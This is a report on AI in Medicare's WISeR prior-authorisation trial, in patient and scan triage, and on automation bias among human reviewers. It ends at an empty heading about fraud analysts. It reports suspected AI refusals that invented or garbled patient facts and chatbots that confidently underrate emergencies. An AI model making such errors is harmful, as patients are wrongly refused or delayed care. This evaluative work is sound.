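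The surgeon can also operate first and then bill Medicare, but may never be paid for the operation. The contractor holds the claim while Innovaccer asks for the medical records, which the surgeon has 45 days to provide. Innovaccer decides within three days of receiving them. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician reviews every claim on this route, including those the company approves, so these claims get more human review than requests made before surgery.

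A refused request can't be formally appealed right away, because Medicare's formal appeals apply to denied claims and there is no claim until the patient has had the treatment. To appeal, a surgeon whose request Innovaccer has refused would have to warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, operate anyway, submit a claim that the contractor will automatically deny, and then contest the denial. A patient who gives up after the first refusal has nothing to appeal, so appeal figures are an even poorer guide to wrongful refusals here than in Medicare Advantage.

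CMS also planned to exempt reliable providers from both kinds of review, starting in July 2026. To qualify, a provider needs at least ten requests and an approval rate of 90%. The companies may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. That limit matters because a company can't earn anything by refusing requests from an exempt provider, so it has a financial reason to keep exemptions rare.

### How much does a company earn from a refusal?

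For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the company

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q.

B is the average amount Medicare recently paid in the region when a patient had the treatment. The discount d is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare already denied on medical grounds in 2025, since the company can't take credit for those savings. The quality multiplier q depends on a score for measures such as accuracy and timeliness. It is 1 for a score of at least 85%, 0.95 for 60% to 84%, and 0.9 for anything lower. CMS's guide of May 2026 sets the companies' share of the savings at 25%, though critics have often put it at up to 20%.

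Suppose B is $17,200, the national average that KFF found for nerve stimulators in 2024, and d is 5%. The company earns nothing for an approval, but for a refusal it earns $4,085 if its quality score is high and $3,677 if its score is in the lowest band.

CMS argues that several rules discourage wrongful refusals. A company loses its payment if it approves a resubmission made within 120 days, or if the provider wins an appeal. It also pays for the review of every resubmission, and CMS pays it only once per patient for a given service. CMS audits the companies' decisions and can withhold payment from a company or remove it from the trial.

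The American Medical Association warned CMS before the launch that paying companies by the volume of refusals could lead them to refuse necessary care. The quality multiplier does little to prevent this. Suppose a company correctly refuses 100 requests of equal value and is paid in full for each. If it also wrongly refuses 12 more and no provider gets those decisions reversed, the lowest quality score cuts its payment to 90%, but CMS now pays it for 112 refusals, which is worth slightly more than 100 full payments. The company therefore earns more by refusing wrongly once it makes more than about 11 wrongful refusals for every 100 correct ones. Beyond that point, deterrence depends on whether providers keep contesting refusals and whether CMS uses its stronger penalties.

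The formula also counts the full average cost of a refused treatment as a saving. It doesn't subtract the cost of any care the patient gets instead, such as a hospital visit for untreated pain.

### CMS's letters to four companies

Much of the evidence about the first months comes from a public-records lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September with Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026), and over 800 more in October with Cohen and Guariglia's *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (2026). *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson's November article in Newsweek, describes the letters that CMS sent to the companies and their replies.

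| State and company | CMS's letter | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | 6 February: 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and had resolved most of the causes |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | 20 February: the portal, due on 5 January, had also missed an extended deadline of 5 February | None in the October release |
| Arizona, Zyter | 27 February: CMS had learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | The faults were technical, did not affect clinical review, and Zyter met deadlines as of 28 February |
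| Washington, Virtix Health | 17 March: providers complained of blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned the pattern of refusals | None in the October release |

Only the letter to Virtix raises doubts about the medical decisions. The other three concern a backlog, missing letters and a portal, which are problems a company can have however well its software reads medical records.

The schedule explains some of the problems. CMS announced WISeR in June 2025 and named the companies in November, about two months before the launch. Zyter told CMS that it had joined about a month after the others. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software lacked some functions and wasn't fully tested. According to EFF, Innovaccer blamed changing requirements and too little time for testing with providers. It planned to approve every request automatically until its system was ready,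 and told CMS that "auto-affirming is the only path available". Innovaccer still hadn't finished some features in April.

Approving every request would have meant no medical screening in Ohio and no income for Innovaccer from refusals. Patients would still have faced the paperwork. In March, Ohio providers complained of long waits, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number. If Innovaccer was still following its plan, some patients were waiting in pain for approvals the company had already decided to give.

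Medicare's own systems caused some of the delays. Providers need a tracking number to get paid, but Medicare's claims system processes requests in batches and can take 24 to 36 hours to create one. The number then goes through the regional contractor and the company before reaching the provider. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Arizona doctors got approval and treated patients, then had their claims denied because the number often arrived days after the approval. One doctor near Phoenix said in May that Medicare hadn't paid him for nine spinal injections, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

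### How long did patients wait?

The most detailed figures come from Washington state. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Sen. Maria Cantwell's office, includes an April survey of 16 hospitals by the state's hospital association. Procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. The University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days on average for an answer, and almost 100 of their patients were waiting for spinal injections.

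One patient in the report is Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He couldn't drive or leave the house while he waited. Despite the delay, his case would count as an approval in the final statistics, and Virtix would earn nothing from the refusal.

The survey has weaknesses. It may be biased, because the hospitals lose time and money under WISeR and Cantwell, a Democrat, opposes it. The 16 hospitals also belong to only three hospital systems, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*. And it's unclear what the report's "pre-WISeR" approval times of one to three days measure, because traditional Medicare required no prior approval for most of these treatments.

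But CMS's own records support the general finding. Status reports from the first few months show that companies missed the three-day limit for many requests, and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. EFF describes these reports as evidence of widespread delays. The reports don't show how many patients became sicker or went without treatment altogether.

### Were the refusals justified?

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved, according to EFF. Providers can resubmit a request many times, so the 20,000 may include several refusals for the same patient. A high refusal rate can mean that doctors were ordering unnecessary treatment, that their staff left out documents, or that the company misapplied the criteria. An independent review of a sample of refusals, like the inspector general's in Medicare Advantage,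 could distinguish between these causes. CMS says that it audits decisions, but EFF's list of the released records includes only the rules for those audits, not their results.

The clearest approval figures come from Texas, where Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after review by a physician, according to Washington Post Intelligence reporting cited by PYMNTS. So out of every 100 requests, about 38 were not approved at first, and physicians approved 22 of those, or 58%.

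The interpretation depends on whether the physicians reviewed the requests before or after a refusal. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes the review as following "initial non-authorization", which could mean either. If this was the clinical review that CMS requires before any refusal, the physicians rejected the initial assessment more often than they confirmed it, and those 22 patients never received a refusal. That suggests human review was correcting the software. If the review came after a refusal, a clinician at the company had already confirmed the 22 decisions that a physician then reversed, which suggests that the first human review had failed.

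Private Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. That rate isn't a fair benchmark for Texas, because CMS chose the WISeR services partly for their history of overuse, so a careful reviewer should refuse more requests for them. Cohere's chief medical officer, Brian Covino, expects approvals to rise as doctors learn which documents to send. The Medicare Policy Initiative cautions that the Texas figures cover a short period in one state.

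### How much of the work does AI do?

CMS requires the companies to use "enhanced technology" but publishes little about what they use. The most specific account comes from Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, but reports differ on its approval rate. Its chief executive, Jeremy Friese, told KFF Health News that the system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. According to Think Global Health, he wrote that Humata immediately approves 88% of all requests, and that a doctor and a nurse review the other 12%.

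The difference affects how many requests people review. Suppose Humata receives 1,000 requests and the records support 800 of them. In the first version, the software approves 704 and people review 296. In the second, it approves 880 and people review 120. Either way, software makes most of the approvals and people review the remaining requests, much as at the private insurers that promise to keep AI out of denials. CMS's stated aim is automatic approval wherever possible.

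A software engineer at one of the companies, who asked not to be named, told Think Global Health that the AI performs much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades. He also said that CMS employees make the final decisions. That contradicts CMS's published rules, under which the company decides, but as an engineer he is better placed to judge the software than the rules. If he is right about the software, it may be an overstatement to call all six "AI companies".

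Doctors suspect that AI caused some refusals by inventing or garbling facts. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck, but the refusal was about the middle of the back. In Oklahoma, the radiologist James Webb recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness as a reason against the surgery. Both language models and tired people make mistakes like these. Friese said he hadn't heard of any such AI errors. CMS could determine whether AI made the error in a particular case by comparing the software's output with the clinician's notes.

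CMS's rules required a clinician to confirm both refusals, so human review failed to catch the mistakes, whether software or a person made them. This matters more than the source of the errors, because CMS presents clinician review as its main protection against wrongful refusals. But two anecdotes aren't enough to show how often that review fails.

EFF asked CMS for any tests that checked the companies' software for accuracy, bias and invented facts. EFF's list of the released records includes contracts, applications and status reports, but no such tests. Until CMS publishes some, outsiders can't tell whether the software applies Medicare's criteria better or worse than the ordinary contractors do.

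### Who has the authority to refuse?

CMS says that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers. The companies apply the existing criteria, and a licensed clinician makes every refusal. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal opinion of 12 May, agrees that the criteria are the same but finds that the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regional contractors to the companies. A contractor still issues the formal denial, but it must follow the company's decision. Medicare pays the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing by refusing a claim.

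The health department, which CMS belongs to, had argued that the notice launching WISeR was only guidance and that its trials are voluntary. GAO replied that WISeR is voluntary for the companies but largely not for doctors and hospitals, who can choose only between a review before treatment and one before payment. GAO concluded that the notice could affect the outcome of claims, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress before the trial began. It didn't decide whether the companies refuse too many requests. It called the effects on coverage decisions unclear and acknowledged the clinician requirement.

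The opinion allowed opponents to seek repeal through a fast procedure that a Senate minority can't block. Democrats introduced a resolution on 20 May. On 16 July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking it up. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the vote followed party lines.

Some Republicans have also opposed the trial. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have banned federal money for WISeR and any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The committee had adopted a similar ban the previous September, but Congress left it out of the final law. The June bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a stopgap spending law that left WISeR running.

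Part of the dispute is about which Medicare services might require prior authorisation next. CMS's plan from June 2025 lists services it could add later, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. A delay of several weeks in these services could do much more harm than it does to most of the current patients. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre responsible for WISeR, told KFF Health News that the agency was not currently considering changes to the list but would keep assessing whether it needed any.

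The stopgap law expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could add the ban to the spending bill that replaces it. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. A separate repeal would still need President Trump's signature, so opponents may have a better chance with a spending bill that he wants for other reasons. If Congress does nothing, the trial will run until the end of 2031.

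## How does AI decide which patients and scans come first?

Hospitals and clinics also use AI to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, how urgently a patient needs care, and which messages staff open first. A patient ranked too low may wait longer or get less attention, though these systems don't usually refuse anyone care. The strongest evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. In emergency triage and message sorting, most studies tested language models on past or invented patients, so it is much less clear whether the models help.

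### What staff see and who waits

| Use | What staff see | What happens to a low-ranked case |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's reading list | A flag or score beside each scan | A radiologist reads it later |
| Emergency department | A suggested urgency level for each patient | The patient waits, and a nurse may reassess them |
| Online intake | The patient's answers and an urgency level, if the case reaches staff | The patient waits for an appointment or gets advice to stay at home |
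| Patients' messages | An inbox sorted by urgency, or with some messages flagged | Staff open the message later |

A patient who follows online intake advice to stay at home may never enter a queue. The other uses mostly avoid this risk. For example, a radiologist will still read a scan at the bottom of a reading list.

### A queue of 100 scans

Suppose a radiologist has 100 scans to read at three minutes each, and five of them show something urgent, such as bleeding in the brain. In random order, an urgent scan waits about 150 minutes on average. The hospital installs software that moves suspicious scans to the front. The software flags four of the five urgent scans and ten others by mistake, so the radiologist reads those 14 scans first.

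| Average wait | Random order | Flagged scans first |
|---|---|---|
| The four urgent scans the software finds | 150 minutes | 20 minutes |
| The urgent scan it misses | 150 minutes | 170 minutes |
| All five urgent scans | 150 minutes | 50 minutes |

The average urgent wait falls by 100 minutes, but the patient whose scan the software missed waits 20 minutes longer than before. False positives lengthen urgent waits. If the software wrongly flagged 40 scans instead of ten, the patient with the missed scan would wait about 215 minutes, and the four whose urgent scans it found would wait about 65.

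The wait also grows when new scans keep arriving. If they arrive as fast as the radiologist reads them, and 14% of them go straight to the front, the missed scan waits about 200 minutes. If the radiologist goes home after reading 60 of the original 100 scans, the missed scan has a 47% chance of being left for the next day, compared with 40% if the scans are read in random order.

Doctors can mark a request as urgent, so real departments don't read scans in random order. The software therefore helps less than in the example, and mainly with patients whose doctors didn't suspect an emergency. The example also assumes that radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as before, but automation bias may make them less careful.

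### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which scans need a second reader. It therefore tested triage more than reading order.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. A commercial scoring model called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The worklist also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding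 was obviously false.

Radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans, but radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning the marks on. Scans with a low score skipped the second reader, but one radiologist still read each of them.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
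| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers and recalled only seven more healthy women. They were instructed to recall nearly all examinations with the software's extra flag, but recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had followed every flag, many more healthy women would have needed tests.

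The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, because they include cancers that the radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported a final rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was large enough to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure, but not that it was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the journal's announcement, says that AI reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%. That claim is too strong, because the data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

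The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 versus 48) and fewer of aggressive types (43 versus 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

The trial also doesn't show what would have happened to the extra cancers if they had gone undetected. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused symptoms. Finding a slow-growing cancer early can lead to treatment the woman didn't need. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no more of the least aggressive early cancers in the AI group than in the control group. Results from the next screening round would help settle the question.

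The researchers used one software product and one type of mammography machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Even so, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started introducing the method.

### Why the trial is stronger evidence than a test on old scans

Many studies run software on old scans and compare its scores with what doctors later found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, for example, reports that the newer of two versions gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers. The first figure overstates the software's benefit, because radiologists had already found those cancers themselves. The second suggests that the software could have helped find some cancers earlier, but only if a radiologist had agreed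 with the high score and recalled the woman.

Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, had earlier worked with Hofvind and colleagues to run an AI system on the previous mammograms of 429 women who later developed interval cancer (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, 2021). All the women had cancer, so the test couldn't measure how many healthy women the system would have flagged, or how radiologists would have handled those flags.

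MASAI measured the whole procedure, including the radiologists' reactions to the scores and the loss of the second reader. The trial assigned women to groups at random, so differences in age or health are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers then followed the women for two years, so cancers that both the software and the radiologist had missed could still count against the method. However, the trial can't show whether the procedure found more cancers because of the scores, the marks on the images or the second reading of high-risk scans, so a hospital that adopts only one of these can't expect the same result.

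### Language models in the emergency department

An emergency nurse usually gives each arriving patient an urgency level, which on the Emergency Severity Index runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Underestimating a patient's urgency (undertriage) can delay vital treatment, and overestimating it (overtriage) takes staff and beds away from others.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared triage ratings by nurses and two language models for 1,505 children who came to an Istanbul hospital in spring 2025. Paediatric specialists who didn't know the nurses' ratings gave the reference ratings. The study was prospective because staff collected the information as the children arrived, but the models rated each child only after the examination and had no influence on care.

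| | Correct | Too low | Too high | Critical children recognised, out of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 53.1% | 34.5% | 12.4% | 48 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 76.1% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 107 |
| Grok 3 | 47.0% | 16.6% | 36.3% | 126 |

ChatGPT 4o overestimated urgency less often than the nurses did, and also underestimated it less often. Grok 3 missed only three critical children, but it did so by labelling about 340 children critical, roughly 210 of whom weren't. In a crowded department, those 210 would compete with the 126 critical children for the same doctors.

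These results don't show that ChatGPT could replace the nurses. The researchers excluded children who came by ambulance or had injuries, and no child in the study was at level 1. Only one doctor rated each child, so some of the nurses' "errors" may be ordinary disagreement about the scale. The models also depended on staff to examine the child and type in the symptoms and vital signs.

In a much larger study, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the details of 39,375 past visits to a Greek hospital. They measured how well the models' ratings agreed with doctors' ratings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model, DeepSeek, scored 0.467, while GPT-5 Instant scored only 0.176. The models generally rated patients as too urgent. The researchers discarded between 2.1%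 and 9.6% of answers, depending on the model, because they were invalid, such as when a model named a clinic that didn't exist. A hospital using one of these models live would need a person ready to rate those patients.

Only a study in which the ratings affect care can show whether patients do better. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) randomly assigned 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system or one of two standard ones. Patients in the AI-supported group had 61% lower odds of dying in the department than those assessed with the Manchester Triage System, a standard system, and a complication rate of 4.42% compared with 10.25%. These effects are very large for a change in how staff rate urgency. The study has a single author and comes from one emergency department, so other hospitals should repeat it before anyone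 relies on the size of the benefit.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a correct triage rating. Some check the rating against what happened to the patient afterwards, but *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) points out that this can make a correct rating look too high. A patient with a dangerous condition may avoid intensive care because staff rated the case as urgent and treated it quickly.

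### When patients describe their symptoms online

General practices increasingly ask patients to describe their problem online before anyone speaks to them. In England, these submissions rose from 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million two years later, according to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026). The review looked for prospective studies of AI triage with real primary care patients and found only four, all testing fixed rules or decision trees. The tools underestimated urgency for 2% to 17.2% of patients and overestimated it for 8% to 29%.

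Those ranges combine very different definitions. In the largest comparison, a Finnish tool rated 151 of 877 patients (17%) as less urgent than a nurse did, yet the researchers classed 97.6% of its ratings as safe. They counted a lower rating as unsafe only when the nurse thought the case was urgent and the tool recommended non-urgent care or self-care. This happened in 21 cases, and the researchers found no harm when they reviewed them. A clinic comparing products therefore needs to know which definition each supplier used.

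Language models show a similar trade-off between rating cases too low and rating them too high. *AcuityBench* (2026) compared models on cases from mild to emergency and found that none had the lowest rate of both errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the fewest cases too low but was relatively likely to rate them too high, while GPT-5-mini did the reverse.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to advise the public, not to sort cases for hospital staff, so a patient can act on a wrong answer before any clinician sees it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) tested it with 60 invented cases. The researchers wrote 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a relative had played down the symptoms, and asked it to choose one of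 four urgency levels.

ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases (52%), advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department immediately. It also overestimated the urgency in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (65%), though it sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

The widely reported 52% figure comes from only four cases covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test of textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. The figure therefore can't be used as the share of all emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. It still shows a serious weakness with patients who are getting worse but can still talk in full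 sentences.

A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to a case in which a man had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the researchers added normal test results, which made no difference to his risk of suicide, the banner appeared in none.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that the test's format affected the main result. Under the original prompt, the model had to pick a letter and could not ask questions. The researchers gave the same four emergencies to six other models and changed the format.

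| Format | Emergency responses rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer with a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 50% |
| Patient's own style, answer with a letter | 21% |

All of the free answers scored as not urgent enough recommended same-day care, which the scoring ranked below going to an emergency department now. Many also told the patient to seek help faster if certain signs appeared. A single-question test can't score what happens when the patient replies.

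This makes the 52% less reliable as a general measure. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that its errors came from the format. Advice to see someone later that day may also be too slow for a patient whose breathing is failing. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such tools may need safety tests before release, as medical devices do.

Newer chatbots still miss some urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk responses too low, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. A chatbot's reported confidence may not help identify these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 emergencies rated too low, all with high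 reported confidence, so a clinic that sent only low-confidence answers to a nurse would have caught none of them.

### Sorting patients' messages

Patients also write to their doctors about anything from a repeat prescription to chest pain. According to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, medical assistants or care coordinators typically read these messages first and pass them on. Software could move urgent messages to the top of the inbox before anyone opens it.

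Reported accuracy is high on simple cases. *Artificial intelligence in chronic kidney disease management* describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 sorted 150 simulated messages from kidney patients into three urgency levels. Over two trials, ChatGPT-4 classified 93% correctly, rating 3–6% as too urgent and 1–4% as not urgent enough. Real messages are often vaguer, and a patient may mention the worrying symptom only in the last line.

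A model can rank patients' messages by comparing two at a time and picking the more urgent, rather than giving each message a level. Many such comparisons produce the full order. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) tests this method and reports better rankings than earlier approaches. Its test sets contain mainly pairs in which the clinician's reply made clear which patient was more urgent, so they provide little evidence about close calls. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, tried the same kind of comparison on notes from 228,104 children's emergency visits. GPT-5-mini picked the more urgent child 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better when the difference in urgency was larger.

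A sorted inbox can also leave a low-ranked message at the bottom indefinitely as new ones arrive above it. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* suggests factoring in how long a message has waited, since some health systems require a reply within 72 hours. For example, if the software scores urgency from 0 to 100 and adds one point for every hour in the inbox, a message that starts at 20 would take 60 hours to match a new message scored 80. That wait is reasonable for a prescription query but far too long for a message about chest pain that the software wrongly scored 20. Staff would still need to look briefly at every message each day to catch that error.

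### Do some groups of patients get worse ratings?

An average error rate can hide a group for whom the software works badly, and few studies can check for this. None of the four primary care studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed compared accuracy by age, sex, ethnicity or income, although some had collected the data. MASAI didn't record race or ethnicity, even though up to 35% of the women it aimed to include were of immigrant background. Gommers and colleagues report that the rise in the share of cancers found at screening in MASAI was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density (dense tissue makes tumours harder to see).

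Ramaswamy and colleagues tested for racial differences in ChatGPT Health. It rated urgency too low in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 8 points lower for Black patients to 14 points higher. A study would need about 2,800 separate cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.7 points. The test is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT Health treats the two groups equally.

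Errors can also vary with the type of illness. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* tested two tools on 10,030 emergency cases and found that both were more likely to give patients with sudden neurological symptoms too low a rating. People's errors vary too. The Istanbul nurses recognised 59.5% of critical children who had a chronic illness but only 28.3% of those who didn't, perhaps because a known illness made the nurses more alert.

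Even a large study could miss unfair ratings if it uses staff decisions as the correct answer. Nedos and colleagues cite research showing that Black and Hispanic patients often get less urgent ratings than white patients. If nurses underestimate how urgent a group's cases are and a model learns to do the same, the model will appear accurate for that group because its ratings match the nurses'. To find the error, researchers would need independent clinicians to rate the same cases without knowing the patient's race or the original rating.

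## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of the machine's mistakes, but in several experiments they accepted many others, including some they would have avoided on their own. Wrong advice is especially hard to resist when it comes with evidence that seems to support it. No published experiment appears to measure how many of an AI agent's mistakes fraud or anti-money-laundering analysts catch. Review also takes time, but doctors at the health insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

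### What it takes to disagree with a machine

Suppose an agent recommends closing an alert about extra cash at a nail salon because the owner told the bank it came from a second shop, but that shop doesn't exist. An analyst who reads only the agent's write-up can't discover this, because the write-up repeats the owner's claim. She needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a business register or a call to the branch, and the time to get it. She also needs enough experience to find the story odd.

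A reviewer also has to be free to act on her doubts. If the bank judges her by how many alerts she closes, every disagreement with the agent counts against her. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuit allege that managers disciplined employees who departed from the tool's predictions. If that is true, more time or training would have made little difference.

Experience can protect reviewers from the AI's mistakes, at least on some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as normal without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal with or without it. People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and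 resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. This is worrying for money-laundering cases, where the missing evidence may be at another bank.

The opposite of automation bias is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. Researchers often measure the two separately, as in *From Text to Trust* (2025). Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person follows, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that the person rejects. An analyst who ignored every recommendation would have no over-reliance, but the bank would gain nothing from the agent.

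In practice, reviewers sometimes rely on AI too much or too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. In other studies, clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust in the AI after seeing it make an error, even though it was performing as well as expected.

### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

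| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. This figure is imprecise because the group had only five radiologists.

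*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and its error rate was high. A real product that gave the wrong category for 30% of mammograms would probably not stay in use for long. But rarer errors could be harder to catch, since a radiologist who has seen 200 good suggestions in a row has little reason to doubt the next one. The radiologists in the experiment read faster as the session went on, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

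### Physicians given flawed advice from ChatGPT

A language model's output can also include arguments for its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases.

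Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given the original advice. They also named the right diagnosis less often (76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%). Half of their advice was sound, so these averages understate the harm from a single error. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the three cases with flawed advice, they scored about 23 points lower on those cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

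The trial shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but it had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also suggests that a training course is weak protection. People who distrust bad advice may still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

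Other professionals have done much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted its error and was less accurate as a result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who hadn't responded. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either the AI or unassisted reviewers. They judged one requirement at a time, which may have made errors easier to spot than in a single overall recommendation.

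### What about fraud and money-laundering analysts?

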